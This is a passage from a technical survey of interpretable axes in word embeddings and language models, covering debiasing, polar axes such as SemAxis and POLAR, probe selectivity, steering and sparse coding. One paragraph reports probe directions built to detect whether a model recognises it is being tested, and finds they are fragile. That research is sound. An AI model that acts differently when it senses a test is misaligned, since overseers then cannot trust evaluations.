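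Flipping the sign of the sentiment value alone moves a vector only slightly. If a vector of length 1 has a sentiment value of 0.1, the cosine between the original and flipped vectors is 1 − 2 × 0.1² = 0.98, so the nearest word will often be the original word. To produce their ranges, Rothe and Schütze multiplied the sentiment axis by 30 and discarded words that were too far away on the other axes. This weighting changes the cosines that the rotation had preserved.

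They tested whether a program could tell pairs of antonyms from pairs of synonyms, but did not measure how often the antonym formula gives the right word. An SVM with a curved boundary received three cosine distances for each pair: on the sentiment axis, on all the other axes and in the whole space. Cosine distance on a single axis can only be 0 or 2, so the first distance shows only whether the two words lie on the same side. F1 rose from 0.66 for an earlier method to 0.82. Recall rose from 0.58 to 0.88, while precision barely changed. This is good evidence that opposites tend to differ in sentiment while remaining similar in other ways, but it doesn't show that flipping a word's sentiment value usually finds its opposite.

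A second test used 35 thesaurus entries that arrange words between two extremes. The correlation between the thesaurus order and the order on the sentiment axis averaged 0.59. It was 0.84 for the range from "beautiful" to "ugly" but only 0.13 for "fat" to "skinny". Many opposites differ in something other than sentiment. Rothe and Schütze think the fat–skinny correlation was low because both extremes are negative, so the words run from negative to neutral and back. When they cut each range in two at the best point, the average rose to 0.70 and the correlation for fat–skinny to 0.67. Choosing the best cut will tend to raise any correlation, but the gain for fat–skinny was far larger than the average gain, which supports their explanation.

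Some properties need more than one axis. Rothe and Schütze found that eight axes worked best for part of speech, which has no natural order from low to high. They used these axes to solve 44% of a set of analogies between related words, such as "prediction" and "predict", while ordinary vector arithmetic solved 26%.

### Removing a gender axis

If one axis holds a property, deleting that axis should delete the property. Researchers have tested this most often with gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, projected occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he", an example of a polar axis. The occupations closest to "she" included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those closest to "he" included "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher". To remove such associations, they took a gender direction g of length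 1 from several pairs of this kind and replaced the vector w of each word that should be neutral with

w − (w·g)g,

which has a value of zero on g. They also described an indirect bias between neutral words. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their calculation gender accounts for 67% of that association.

Dufter and Schütze removed a gender axis they had found with DensRay. Before the removal, "housewife" had a cosine of 0.34 with "man" and 0.55 with "woman". Afterwards, the occupation that leaned most towards "woman" was "lawyer", whose cosine was 0.16 with "man" and 0.27 with "woman". By this measure, the largest biases had roughly halved. The occupations that leaned most towards "woman" no longer matched the usual stereotypes, but those that leaned most towards "man", such as "captain" and "marksman", still did.

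Comparing words with "man" and "woman" is a narrow test. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender in the original embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues. After the gender direction was removed, a clustering algorithm given no gender labels sorted these words into two clusters, which matched the original lean for 92.5% of them. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the removal. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lay close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

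One possible reason for this is that the gender direction is not the best axis for separating stereotyped words, so other axes still contain part of the property. *Null It Out* (2020) makes this argument and proposes training a linear classifier, removing its axis, and repeating this on what remains until no linear classifier succeeds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that this usually takes 10 to 15 rounds with SVMs. They found that a single removal is enough if the axis is the difference between the two group averages, because the averages then coincide and no other axis can separate them. With a third group of neutral words, they removed two such differences. A linear classifier was then 34% accurate, about the same as guessing among three groups.

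The other reason is that some of the information isn't on any axis. In the same experiments, a non-linear classifier was still 82% accurate after the removal. Neighbouring words can share a gender association even if no straight line through the space orders all words by it.

*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, by Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), compares two measures of gender bias as more directions are removed from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The first measure is the average projection on the gender direction. Removing the first principal component of the differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she" brings it close to zero. This is almost true by definition, because the removed component is nearly the same direction that the measure uses. The second measure compares average cosines between groups of words, such as occupations and gendered words. It falls more slowly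 and sometimes rises again, while each further removal changes more of the words' nearest neighbours.

### Finding an axis or imposing one

A labelled axis can succeed because the embedding already contains the property or because the labels create the axis. In some methods, the labels clearly create it. GN-GloVe, which Gonen and Goldberg also tested, adds a term to its training objective that pushes gender into the last coordinate. Şenel and colleagues similarly pushed groups of words from a thesaurus toward higher values on GloVe's axes.

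Densifier, DensRay and SVMs do not change the word vectors, so they cannot add information, but they can still fit meaningless labels. Rothe and colleagues trained on 77 words in a space with 400 axes. If none of the 77 vectors is a linear combination of the others, some axis separates the words perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. Good results on the training words are therefore no evidence that the axis captures a real property. Results on new words are much better evidence, because random labels for one set of words cannot be used to predict the labels of another.

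Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how large this effect can be. A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal vectors. They used vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so the same word can appear in both training and test sentences. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy. When they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the probe still reached 71.2% because it could memorise words. They recommend reporting the difference, here 26 points, which they call selectivity.

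Passing this test does not mean that a property has a unique axis. The SVM and the difference of averages give different axes for the same sentiment labels, and both predict new words well. Rotating the embedding at random would not change these results, because the labelled axis would rotate with the vectors. The experiments therefore show that sentiment can be read linearly from the embedding, but the labels determined which property was tested.

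The remaining axes become no easier to interpret. Densifier's formula for a single property involves only q, so rotating the other 399 axes among themselves doesn't change its value. To complete the rotation for an SVM, Dufter and Schütze suggest filling in the other axes at random. Rothe and colleagues hoped to divide an embedding into a dozen or so labelled subspaces, but that would require a word list for each, and properties that nobody had thought to label would stay hidden.

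### Labelled axes in language models

Researchers now commonly use the difference between averages to study large language models, with labelled texts in place of labelled words. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests it on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Its score for detecting a concept is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it. The difference of averages scored 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940. But a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model's activations, scored 0.914, so most of the success in detection could come from the vocabulary of the texts.

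Wu and colleagues also added each direction to the model's activations to see whether its answers would express the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, the difference of averages scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098, although both detected concepts equally well. An axis that predicts a property well may therefore have little influence on what the network does. Better examples may increase that influence. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 directions from pairs of stories that differed only in the chosen concept, such as honesty and deception. Their best settings scored between 1.18 and 1.27 on a similar scale, but their task was easier because the prompts were already about the theme of each concept.

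Scherbakov and colleagues also measured how many examples it takes to determine an axis. With eight stories for each side, the directions separated new stories well, with typical scores between 0.81 and 0.93, but two directions built from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories for each side, the cosine was above 0.99, so an axis can predict well with far fewer examples than it needs to be stable.

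More examples don't help if they all share the same accidental feature. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël paired each of six wordings for a test with each of six wordings for ordinary use, and put all 36 pairs around identical tasks. Directions from the same pair had a cosine of 0.9995 even when they came from different tasks, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. For one family of four models, changing only the wording for ordinary use changed the correlation between model size and the detection score from −0.82 to 0.94.

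## What do axes named by pairs of opposites show?

Two opposite words, such as "hot" and "cold", are enough to define and name a polar axis, whereas Densifier and its relatives require a list of words that people have already sorted into two groups. The idea is older than word embeddings. *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1967; first published in 1957) presented the semantic differential, a kind of questionnaire in which people rate a word or an idea on scales between opposites, usually by ticking one of seven spaces. A respondent might place "love" close to the friendship end of a scale from rivalry to friendship. Factor analyses of such ratings found the same three factors in dozens of cultures: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

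### Reading words off a line

In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) apply the same idea to word vectors. They average the vectors of the words at each pole and subtract one average from the other. A word's score is the cosine between its vector and this difference. Their 732 axes come from antonyms in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and crowdworkers confirmed that the words in each pair are opposites.

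With balanced labels, DensRay also finds the line between two group averages, so SemAxis should perform much like Densifier, and it does. With ten hand-picked words at each pole, SemAxis produced sentiment scores that had a Kendall's τ of 0.48 with human ratings of general English, compared with 0.46 for Densifier. On Twitter, the values were 0.57 for SemAxis and 0.55 for Densifier.

An and colleagues measured accuracy only for sentiment, while Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) tested 17 properties in *Semantic projection*. A single cosine between "dolphin" and "alligator" can't express both that the animals are similar in size and that they differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In GloVe, they drew a line from "small", "little" and "tiny" to "large", "big" and "huge", and similar lines for danger, intelligence and other properties. They then compared the positions of words on these lines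 with ratings by 25 people for each of 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals and size.

The median correlation was 0.47, which is respectable given that the median correlation between one rater and the average of the others was only 0.76. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. A few extreme cases, such as whales and mice, do not explain the success. In the 31 combinations with significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.62 to 0.50, but agreement among the raters fell by a similar amount.

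### The choice of pole words

Both poles are necessary. When Grand and colleagues used only the end with more of a property, such as "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the other end it was 0. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), which builds polar axes in models trained on images and text, gives a reason: a component common to almost all words dominates each word's vector. Suppose that

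big = c + s + b and small = c + s − b,

where c is common to nearly all words, s is common to words about size, and b is the contrast. A projection on "big" mixes all three, while the difference is 2b.

With real antonyms, the result depends on which words are chosen as the poles. An and colleagues paired each of ten positive words with each of ten negative ones and measured how often the resulting axis placed a positive test word above a negative one. The average was 78.2%. The axis from "good" to "bad" scored 92.4%, about as high as an axis built from all twenty words, but the one from "happy" to "evil" scored only 67.2%. Most of the 100 pairs, like "happy" and "evil", were not true opposites, so the test probably exaggerates how unreliable a well-chosen pair is.

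Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each pole word raised the average to 80.6%. But neighbours can also bring in the wrong meaning. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, give the example of an axis from "green" to "experienced", where the neighbours of "green" include "red" but not "inexperienced". They instead took synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and checked each axis by leaving out one adjective at a time. If the axis is consistent, the missing word should fall on its own side. In GloVe, only 503 of 723 axes passed at both poles. East–west and left–right were among the worst. They may be hard to learn from text because the two words of each pair occur in nearly the same sentences.

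Grand and colleagues also checked whether lines for the same property agree with one another. Three words at each end give nine possible lines, and each line had an average cosine of 0.533 with the average of the other eight, compared with 0.095 for lines from a different property. But the nine lines share their end words, so six word vectors of equal length that are all equally similar to one another would give a cosine of 0.43 even if the words had nothing to do with size. Much of the agreement therefore comes from reusing the words, so the correlation with human ratings is better evidence that the lines measure what their names suggest.

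### POLAR

SemAxis gives each word a separate reading on every line. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, use the lines to replace the embedding. They start from 1,468 antonym pairs and compute a difference vector d₁, d₂, … for each. For a word vector x, they then look for numbers y₁, y₂, … that rebuild it:

y₁d₁ + y₂d₂ + … = x.

These numbers are the word's new coordinates, each named after an antonym pair. The program finds them with the pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse of a matrix to matrices that are not square. In a 300-dimensional space, an exact solution usually doesn't exist with fewer than 300 pairs, so the pseudoinverse gives the closest fit. With 1,468 pairs, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and the pseudoinverse gives the one whose coordinates have the smallest sum of squares.

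That choice greatly affects what the coordinates mean. For example, x = (1, 1) can be written as a combination of the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. If the third coordinate is c, the other two are both 1 − c/√2. The table compares three of the possible codes.

| Code | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 1 | 1.71 |
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 2 | 1.41 |

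The word lies exactly on the third direction, so the most readable code is (0, 0, 1.41). This code also has the smallest sum of absolute values, the quantity that sparse coding penalises. POLAR returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) instead, because it minimises the sum of squares, which is smaller for several moderate values than for one large one. Its codes are long but generally not sparse.

Least squares also divides a value among similar pairs. Suppose the list contains ten antonym pairs whose differences all equal the same vector d, and no other pair overlaps with them. To rebuild a word at d, POLAR gives each pair a value of 0.1, whereas a single pair would get 1. A coordinate therefore depends on what else is on the list, and a pair with few near-duplicates has an advantage in the ranking. This may help explain why the top five pairs for "phone" include odd ones like fix–science and dumb–philosophical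 along with mobile–stationary and ear–eye. SemAxis does not have this problem, because adding an axis does not change a word's values on the existing ones.

### Why POLAR is not a rotation

Let D be the table whose rows are the difference vectors, and let G = DᵀD. When the differences span the whole space, POLAR's coordinates are

y = DG⁻¹x,

and the dot product of the new vectors for two words x and x′ is xᵀG⁻¹x′. The cosines stay the same for every pair of words only if G is a multiple of the identity matrix, which real antonym pairs are very unlikely to produce. In the example with three directions,

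G = [1.5 0.5; 0.5 1.5].

Two words at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), receive the codes (0.75, −0.25, 0.35) and (−0.25, 0.75, 0.35), which have a cosine of −0.33.

POLAR with 1,468 pairs thus applies an oblique transformation that turns the original 300 coordinates into 1,468 numbers. It adds no information, and it loses none as long as the differences span the space. This matters for the test results, some of which are in the table. The similarity and relatedness rows give correlations with human ratings, and the other rows give accuracy, so higher values are better throughout.

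| Test | word2vec | word2vec with POLAR | GloVe | GloVe with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| Word similarity (SimLex-999) | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.455 |
| Word relatedness (WS353-R) | 0.635 | 0.554 | 0.600 | 0.683 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Articles on Christianity or atheism | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.876 | 0.852 |

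Mathew and colleagues conclude that POLAR makes embeddings interpretable with little loss of performance. The scores support the claim about performance. On nine sets of similarity and relatedness ratings, POLAR lowered the correlation for word2vec in eight and raised it for GloVe in seven. But the gains for GloVe do not show whether the names fit the axes. The new cosines depend only on G, so any other difference vectors with the same G would give the same similarity scores, even if the pairs were meaningless. Park and colleagues had already found that oblique transformations without labels can bring cosines closer to human ratings.

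### Selecting pairs, and the breakdown near 300

Mathew and colleagues also tried two rules for choosing a shorter list of pairs. The first keeps the pairs on which words vary most. The second starts with the pair of highest variance and keeps adding the pair whose average dot product with those already chosen is lowest. The printed formula has no absolute value, so after "hot–cold" it would rank "cold–hot" above a pair at right angles. Both rules beat random selection when the list was very short, but with more pairs all three methods performed about equally well. On most tests, 400 pairs were enough to come close to the original embedding's performance, and about 200 were enough for sentiment.

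In between, near 300 pairs, the method fails because the coordinates become huge and unstable. Suppose two directions in the plane lie at 0° and 1°. Rebuilding the vector (0, 1) takes about −57.3 of the first and 57.3 of the second, which almost cancel, and a tiny change to either direction would change both numbers drastically. With 300 pairs in 300 dimensions, some combination of the differences is almost certain to come close to zero in this way, and there are no spare pairs that would allow smaller coordinates. With many more pairs, the coordinates become small again. Mathew and colleagues left the region around 300 out of their plots and suggested regularisation, which would make the coordinates smaller and more stable at a small loss of accuracy.

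### Do people choose the same pairs?

Mathew and colleagues tested the axis names on 100 randomly selected words. For each word, three annotators saw ten antonym pairs in random order and picked the five that described it best. Five of the pairs had the largest POLAR values for that word, positive or negative, and the other five came at random from the lower half of POLAR's ranking for the word. The researchers ranked the pairs by votes. The table shows how often the annotators' top choices were all among POLAR's five, and gives results from a later study of SensePOLAR, a version of POLAR for words in context.

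| Annotators' top choices | POLAR, 100 words | SensePOLAR, 15 words | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.5 |
| Top 2 | 0.667 | 0.558 | 0.22 |
| Top 3 | 0.420 | 0.312 | 0.08 |
| Top 4 | 0.222 | 0.187 | 0.02 |
| All 5 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.004 |

These results are far better than chance, so a large POLAR value usually indicates that the pair suits the word. But the test was easy because the distractors came from the lower half, so the annotators never had to choose between a pair that POLAR ranked fifth and one that it ranked sixth or sixtieth. The results therefore don't show that the top five are the best five among 1,468. Even on this easy test, the annotators chose exactly POLAR's five pairs for fewer than one word in ten. For "unlock", they preferred fee–freebie and power–weakness, while POLAR's top pairs included foolish–intelligent and curve–square. The annotators also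 agreed on only 2.4 of their five choices on average, so human judgement is an imprecise standard here.

A high value can reflect an association rather than a property of the thing named. "Phone" scores high on mobile–stationary at least partly because people write "mobile phone". Lucy and colleagues found the same problem with occupations. Health workers lean towards "unhealthy" because they work with people who are ill.

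### Opposites in context

POLAR gives each word one vector, so it can't distinguish the "right" that means correct from the "right" that is a direction. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) uses BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. WordNet has more than 6,000 pairs of opposite senses, and SensePOLAR uses the 1,763 that have example sentences for both words. It averages BERT's vectors for a word over these sentences to get a vector for each sense, then follows the same steps as POLAR. One axis runs from black to white as colours and another from black to white as ethnicities. Words such as "milk" and "coal" have clear values on the colour axis and values near zero on the ethnicity axis.

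Replacing BERT's vectors with these codes changed the F1 score by at most 0.03 points on two versions of SQuAD, a reading test. Scores fell more on some tasks with little training data, for example from 63.2% to 59.9% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The small losses are unsurprising because Engler and colleagues retrained the final layers, which could learn to undo much of the transformation.

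Their survey of human choices covered only 15 words, so it is weaker evidence than the one for POLAR. The figures also need checking, because the value for the top choice matches POLAR's to three decimal places, and the value for the top two is about 65% in the text but 0.558 in the table. A second experiment tested the method's main purpose more directly. People saw a word's top ten axes and chose which of two senses the word had in a hidden sentence. They were right about 95% of the time, but the researchers had picked the examples by hand. Association remains a problem even when the method uses context. For example, "doctor" leans strongly towards "guilty" on the innocent-guilty axis, probably because the news seldom mentions innocent doctors.

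Lucy and colleagues show that context alone does not guarantee better axes. With random sentences from Wikipedia, BERT produced only 393 consistent axes, fewer than GloVe's 503. They then hid the adjective in each sentence, had BERT predict it, and kept only the sentences where BERT rated the adjective's synonyms as more likely than its antonyms. A sentence like "The soup was ___" fits both "hot" and "cold", so it does little to distinguish them. With the selected sentences and standardised coordinates, the number of consistent axes rose to 512.

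### Overlapping axes in large language models

The SemAxis axes are mostly nearly perpendicular to one another. The average absolute cosine between two axes is 0.062, compared with about 0.046 for random directions in 300 dimensions. But the 732 axes cover very different topics, and An and colleagues had removed pairs that were too similar. The scales that psychologists use overlap more.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 axes, each from ten antonym pairs, in the embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models. They compared words' projections onto these axes with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on the same scales. For 301 words, the correlations between projections and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Pairs with higher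 cosines tended to be scales on which people's ratings were also more strongly correlated, and the correlation between these two measures was 0.76 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

Removing the overlap can therefore remove meaning. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embedding before drawing the axes, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. POLAR's multiplication by G⁻¹ has a similar effect because it shrinks directions that many antonym pairs share, so plain projections may match human judgement better than POLAR's coordinates.

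Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with 32 axes in the middle layers of two Llama models. If all the axes were at right angles and equally long, any three principal components would explain 9.4% of their variance. The first three explained more than 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Together, they span nearly the same space as the three main components of the human ratings. Only the component for good and bad closely matches its counterpart in the ratings, which reflects the familiar problem that the data determine the space better than the rotation of the axes within it.

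*Emo-H2A* (2026) seems to disagree. It reports nearly orthogonal axes for valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (calm or excited) and dominance (submissive or dominant), with absolute cosines of at most 0.194 in a small Qwen model and 0.158 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Kozlowski and colleagues call cosines of this size substantial. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, like that Llama model's, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The choice of axes also matters. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) links valence, arousal and dominance to the three factors of the semantic differential, which summarise many overlapping scales. Such summaries should overlap less with one another than "kind–cruel" does with "good–bad".

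All these studies depend on someone choosing the opposites. *TOPol* (2025) instead describes a program that searches collections of texts for contrasts, without using ratings. In every topic it found an axis close to sentiment, with cosines between 0.71 and 0.97. But of the 543 stable axes it found, 106 were nearly at right angles to sentiment, and some contrasted subject matter or style. A list of evaluative adjectives would probably miss many of these.

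The overlap also affects what happens when someone changes a model's activations along one axis. If f and g are two axes of length 1, adding αf to a word's vector w changes its value on g to

(w + αf)·g = w·g + α(f·g),

so the side effect grows with the cosine f·g. The models' answers follow this geometry. Kozlowski and colleagues moved words such as "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked Gemma whether it associated them more with "kind" or "cruel". In the smallest model, the probability of an answer shifted by about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes. Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern in Llama's middle layers. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the intended effects, so the larger model seems harder to steer in general and its axes are not necessarily more independent.

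## How does a sparse overcomplete code work, and what can it show that a rotation cannot?

A sparse overcomplete code learns its directions, called atoms, from the word vectors and uses only some of them for each word. Unlike an orthogonal rotation, it can have more directions than the embedding has axes, and they don't have to be at right angles. The same is true of POLAR's 1,468 directions, but POLAR's codes are not sparse, and someone has to supply the word pairs.

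### Three groups in a plane

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding contains three equally large groups of words: countries, jobs and foods. All the vectors have length 1, and the groups point at 0°, 120° and 240°. If θ is the angle between a group and an axis, the group's value on that axis is cos θ, and the fourth power of this value is

cos⁴θ = 3/8 + ½ cos 2θ + ⅛ cos 4θ.

If we sum this over the three groups, counting each once, the cosine terms cancel because doubling or quadrupling the three angles leaves them evenly spaced around the circle. The sum is therefore 3 × 3/8 = 9/8 on every axis at every rotation. The sum of the squares is likewise always 3/2.

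Quartimax, varimax and the other Crawford–Ferguson rules depend only on these two sums, so every rotation gets the same score. PCA can't single out a rotation either, because the variance is the same in all directions, and neither can kurtosis-based ICA. The table shows two of these equally good rotations and a code with three atoms, each pointing at one group.

| | Given axes | Turned by 45° | Three atoms |
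|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Jobs | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.26, 0.97) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Foods | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.97, −0.26) | (0, 0, 1) |

In the three-atom code, each word has one active entry and each atom has one meaning. No entry is negative, so a reader doesn't have to work out what the opposite of "food" might be. Two atoms would not be enough, because non-negative combinations of two atoms reach only the wedge between them.

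The same holds in higher dimensions. A dictionary can contain more directions than the space has dimensions if the directions may overlap. In 300 dimensions the overlap can be slight, because random directions are nearly at right angles. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the superposition hypothesis, which holds that neural networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. *From superposition to sparse codes* defines superposition more broadly, as features adding up linearly with at least some of their directions not at right angles.

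Overlap between atoms makes the features harder to read. The country vector has a projection of −0.5 on both the job and food atoms, although a country is neither. Because projections can be nonzero even for absent features, a sparse coding algorithm has to infer which atoms are present.

### The sparse coding objective

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied this idea to existing word embeddings. Let xᵢ be the original vector of word i, D a matrix whose columns are the atoms, and aᵢ the word's new code. Their program looks for the D and the codes that minimise

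Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖₁ + τ‖D‖².

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between each word vector and its reconstruction from the atoms. In the second term, ‖aᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, known as the ℓ1 norm, and λ sets how heavily it is penalised. The third term is a small penalty on the size of the atoms. Without it, the program could double every atom and halve every code, which would halve the ℓ1 penalty without making the codes any sparser.

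A penalty on absolute values produces exact zeros, unlike a penalty on squares. Take a single atom of length 1 and a word whose value along it is x. The code a that minimises (x − a)² + λ|a| is

a = x − λ/2 if x > λ/2, and a = 0 if x lies between −λ/2 and λ/2,

with the mirror image for negative values. Small values disappear completely, and larger ones shrink by λ/2. With a squared penalty, λa², the best code would be x/(1 + λ), which is never zero unless x is. The shrinkage is a cost. With λ = 0.1, the country code in the three-group example becomes (0.95, 0, 0), and the rebuilt vector is 5% too short.

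If the atoms stay fixed, finding the codes is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Finding the atoms and codes together is not convex. In the three-group example, swapping the jobs atom with the foods atom, along with their codes, gives an equally good solution. If the problem were convex, the average of the two solutions would be at least as good. But averaging the two atoms cancels their vertical parts, and the averaged solution no longer separates the two groups.

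Faruqui and colleagues also made a version with non-negative codes. (The printed formula requires the atoms to be non-negative too, but the text restricts only the codes. The text must reflect what they intended, because non-negative codes and atoms could not rebuild the negative coordinates of a word vector.) A rotated axis can have months at one end and words of criticism at the other. A non-negative code avoids this because each group can have its own atom.

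For a binary version, they replaced every positive entry with 1. Searching for the best binary code directly would have been impractical because 100,000 words and 1,000 atoms give about 100 million yes-or-no variables. They then clustered the words into 100 groups by their binary GloVe codes. One group includes "dress", "shirt" and "pants", another has years such as 1975 and 1976, and a third includes "hot", "fresh", "fish", "wine" and "salt".

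### How sparse is sparse?

Faruqui and colleagues expanded 300-dimensional GloVe and skip-gram vectors to 3,000 entries, of which 91% and 92%, respectively, were zero. The average GloVe word therefore has about 270 active entries, so a reader who wants to understand one word completely has almost as many numbers to look at as in the original vector. The gain in interpretability comes mainly from each atom being active for fewer words.

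The high share of zeros was also partly a requirement. Faruqui and colleagues tried three values of λ and two dictionary sizes, 10 and 20 times the original number of axes. Among the combinations that made at least 90% of the entries zero, they kept the one that best matched human ratings of word similarity. GloVe's 3,000 atoms therefore reflect a choice between two preset sizes, not a number determined by the data.

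### Word senses as sums of atoms

A much sparser code is possible if the aim is to find the main senses of each word. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but an ordinary embedding has only one vector for it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector is approximately a weighted sum,

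v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + …,

where v(tie₁), v(tie₂) and so on are the vectors the senses would have had if someone had labelled each occurrence in the text. Under their model of how text arises, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of its contexts. If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" refer to clothing, 70% of that average comes from clothing contexts, so α₁ is 0.7.

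To test this, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new token throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the token. With 1,000 such pairs, GloVe's vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted sums. When they merged about 90% of the vocabulary this way, the cosine was still 0.77.

They also tested real ambiguous words, using definitions and example sentences from WordNet to build a vector for each sense. The cosine between a word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector and three senses in 300 dimensions. The prediction holds reasonably well for natural words, though less closely than for the artificial ones.

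The sum alone does not reveal the senses, because a vector can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by making words share the parts. They learned roughly 2,000 atoms and used a fixed limit of five per word instead of the ℓ1 penalty. A clothing atom can then be part of "tie", "blouse" and "jacket". The table lists three of the nearest words to each atom used for "tie" and "spring".

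| Atoms for "tie" | Atoms for "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

Most of these atoms fit "tie", but the opera atom has nothing to do with it, and two others are both about sport, so the five atoms are not five separate senses. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often mistakes. They reason that the squares of a word's coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of its vector, so the more atoms a word uses, the smaller some coefficients must be, until they are indistinguishable from noise. About 100 of the 2,000 atoms seemed meaningless, either because very many words used them or because no words were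 close to them.

The program allowed negative coefficients, but most were positive. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the topics a word appears in explain its contexts better than the topics it doesn't appear in.

They then tested their method with a "police lineup", in which it had to pick out the true senses of an ambiguous word from 20 candidates, each described by eight related words. When the method chose four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, which is similar to how graduate students who were not native speakers of English performed. The method had to use the original word vectors as well, because WordNet has far more senses than the 2,000 atoms, so the result is not due to the atoms alone.

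No rotation could give a comparable list, because most of the 2,000 topics would have to share its 300 axes or spread over several.

### Atoms with names, and what a short code loses

Someone has to name each learned atom by reading its nearest words. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoids this step by using the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as the atoms, plus 11 directions for grammar. Without its grammar terms, the code for "carbon" begins 0.79 × "nitrogen" + 0.3 × "fossil" + 0.13 × "wood" + 0.11 × "global". Because the dictionary is fixed, the program only has to find the codes, which is a convex problem.

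Even so, the names can be misleading. A classifier for film reviews gave a large positive weight to the atom named "shall", which is hard to explain from the name alone. The top words on the atom's axis are "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it represents a formal tone that is probably rare in angry reviews.

Templeton also measured how much accuracy a short code loses on word analogies. The table gives the accuracy of the codes and of the 300-dimensional vectors rebuilt from them.

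| | Average active entries | Accuracy, codes | Accuracy, rebuilt vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fastText vectors | 300 | 0.88 | – |
| Weak penalty | 127 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Strong penalty | 20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With the weak penalty, the atoms rebuild the vectors well, and most of the loss comes from comparing the codes by cosine. Two words with similar vectors can use different atoms, which makes their codes look unrelated. With the strong penalty, even the rebuilt vectors lose much of the information. An orthogonal rotation causes neither kind of loss.

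### SPINE and sparse autoencoders

Faruqui and colleagues' method has to solve a small optimisation problem for every word. *SPINE* replaced this search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder computes the code z from the word vector x in one step, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

z = f(xWₑ + bₑ), x̃ = zWₒ + bₒ.

The matrices and the constants bₑ and bₒ are learned. The function f sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1, so every entry of the code lies between 0 and 1. The rows of Wₒ are the atoms, and there are 1,000 of them for vectors with 300 axes.

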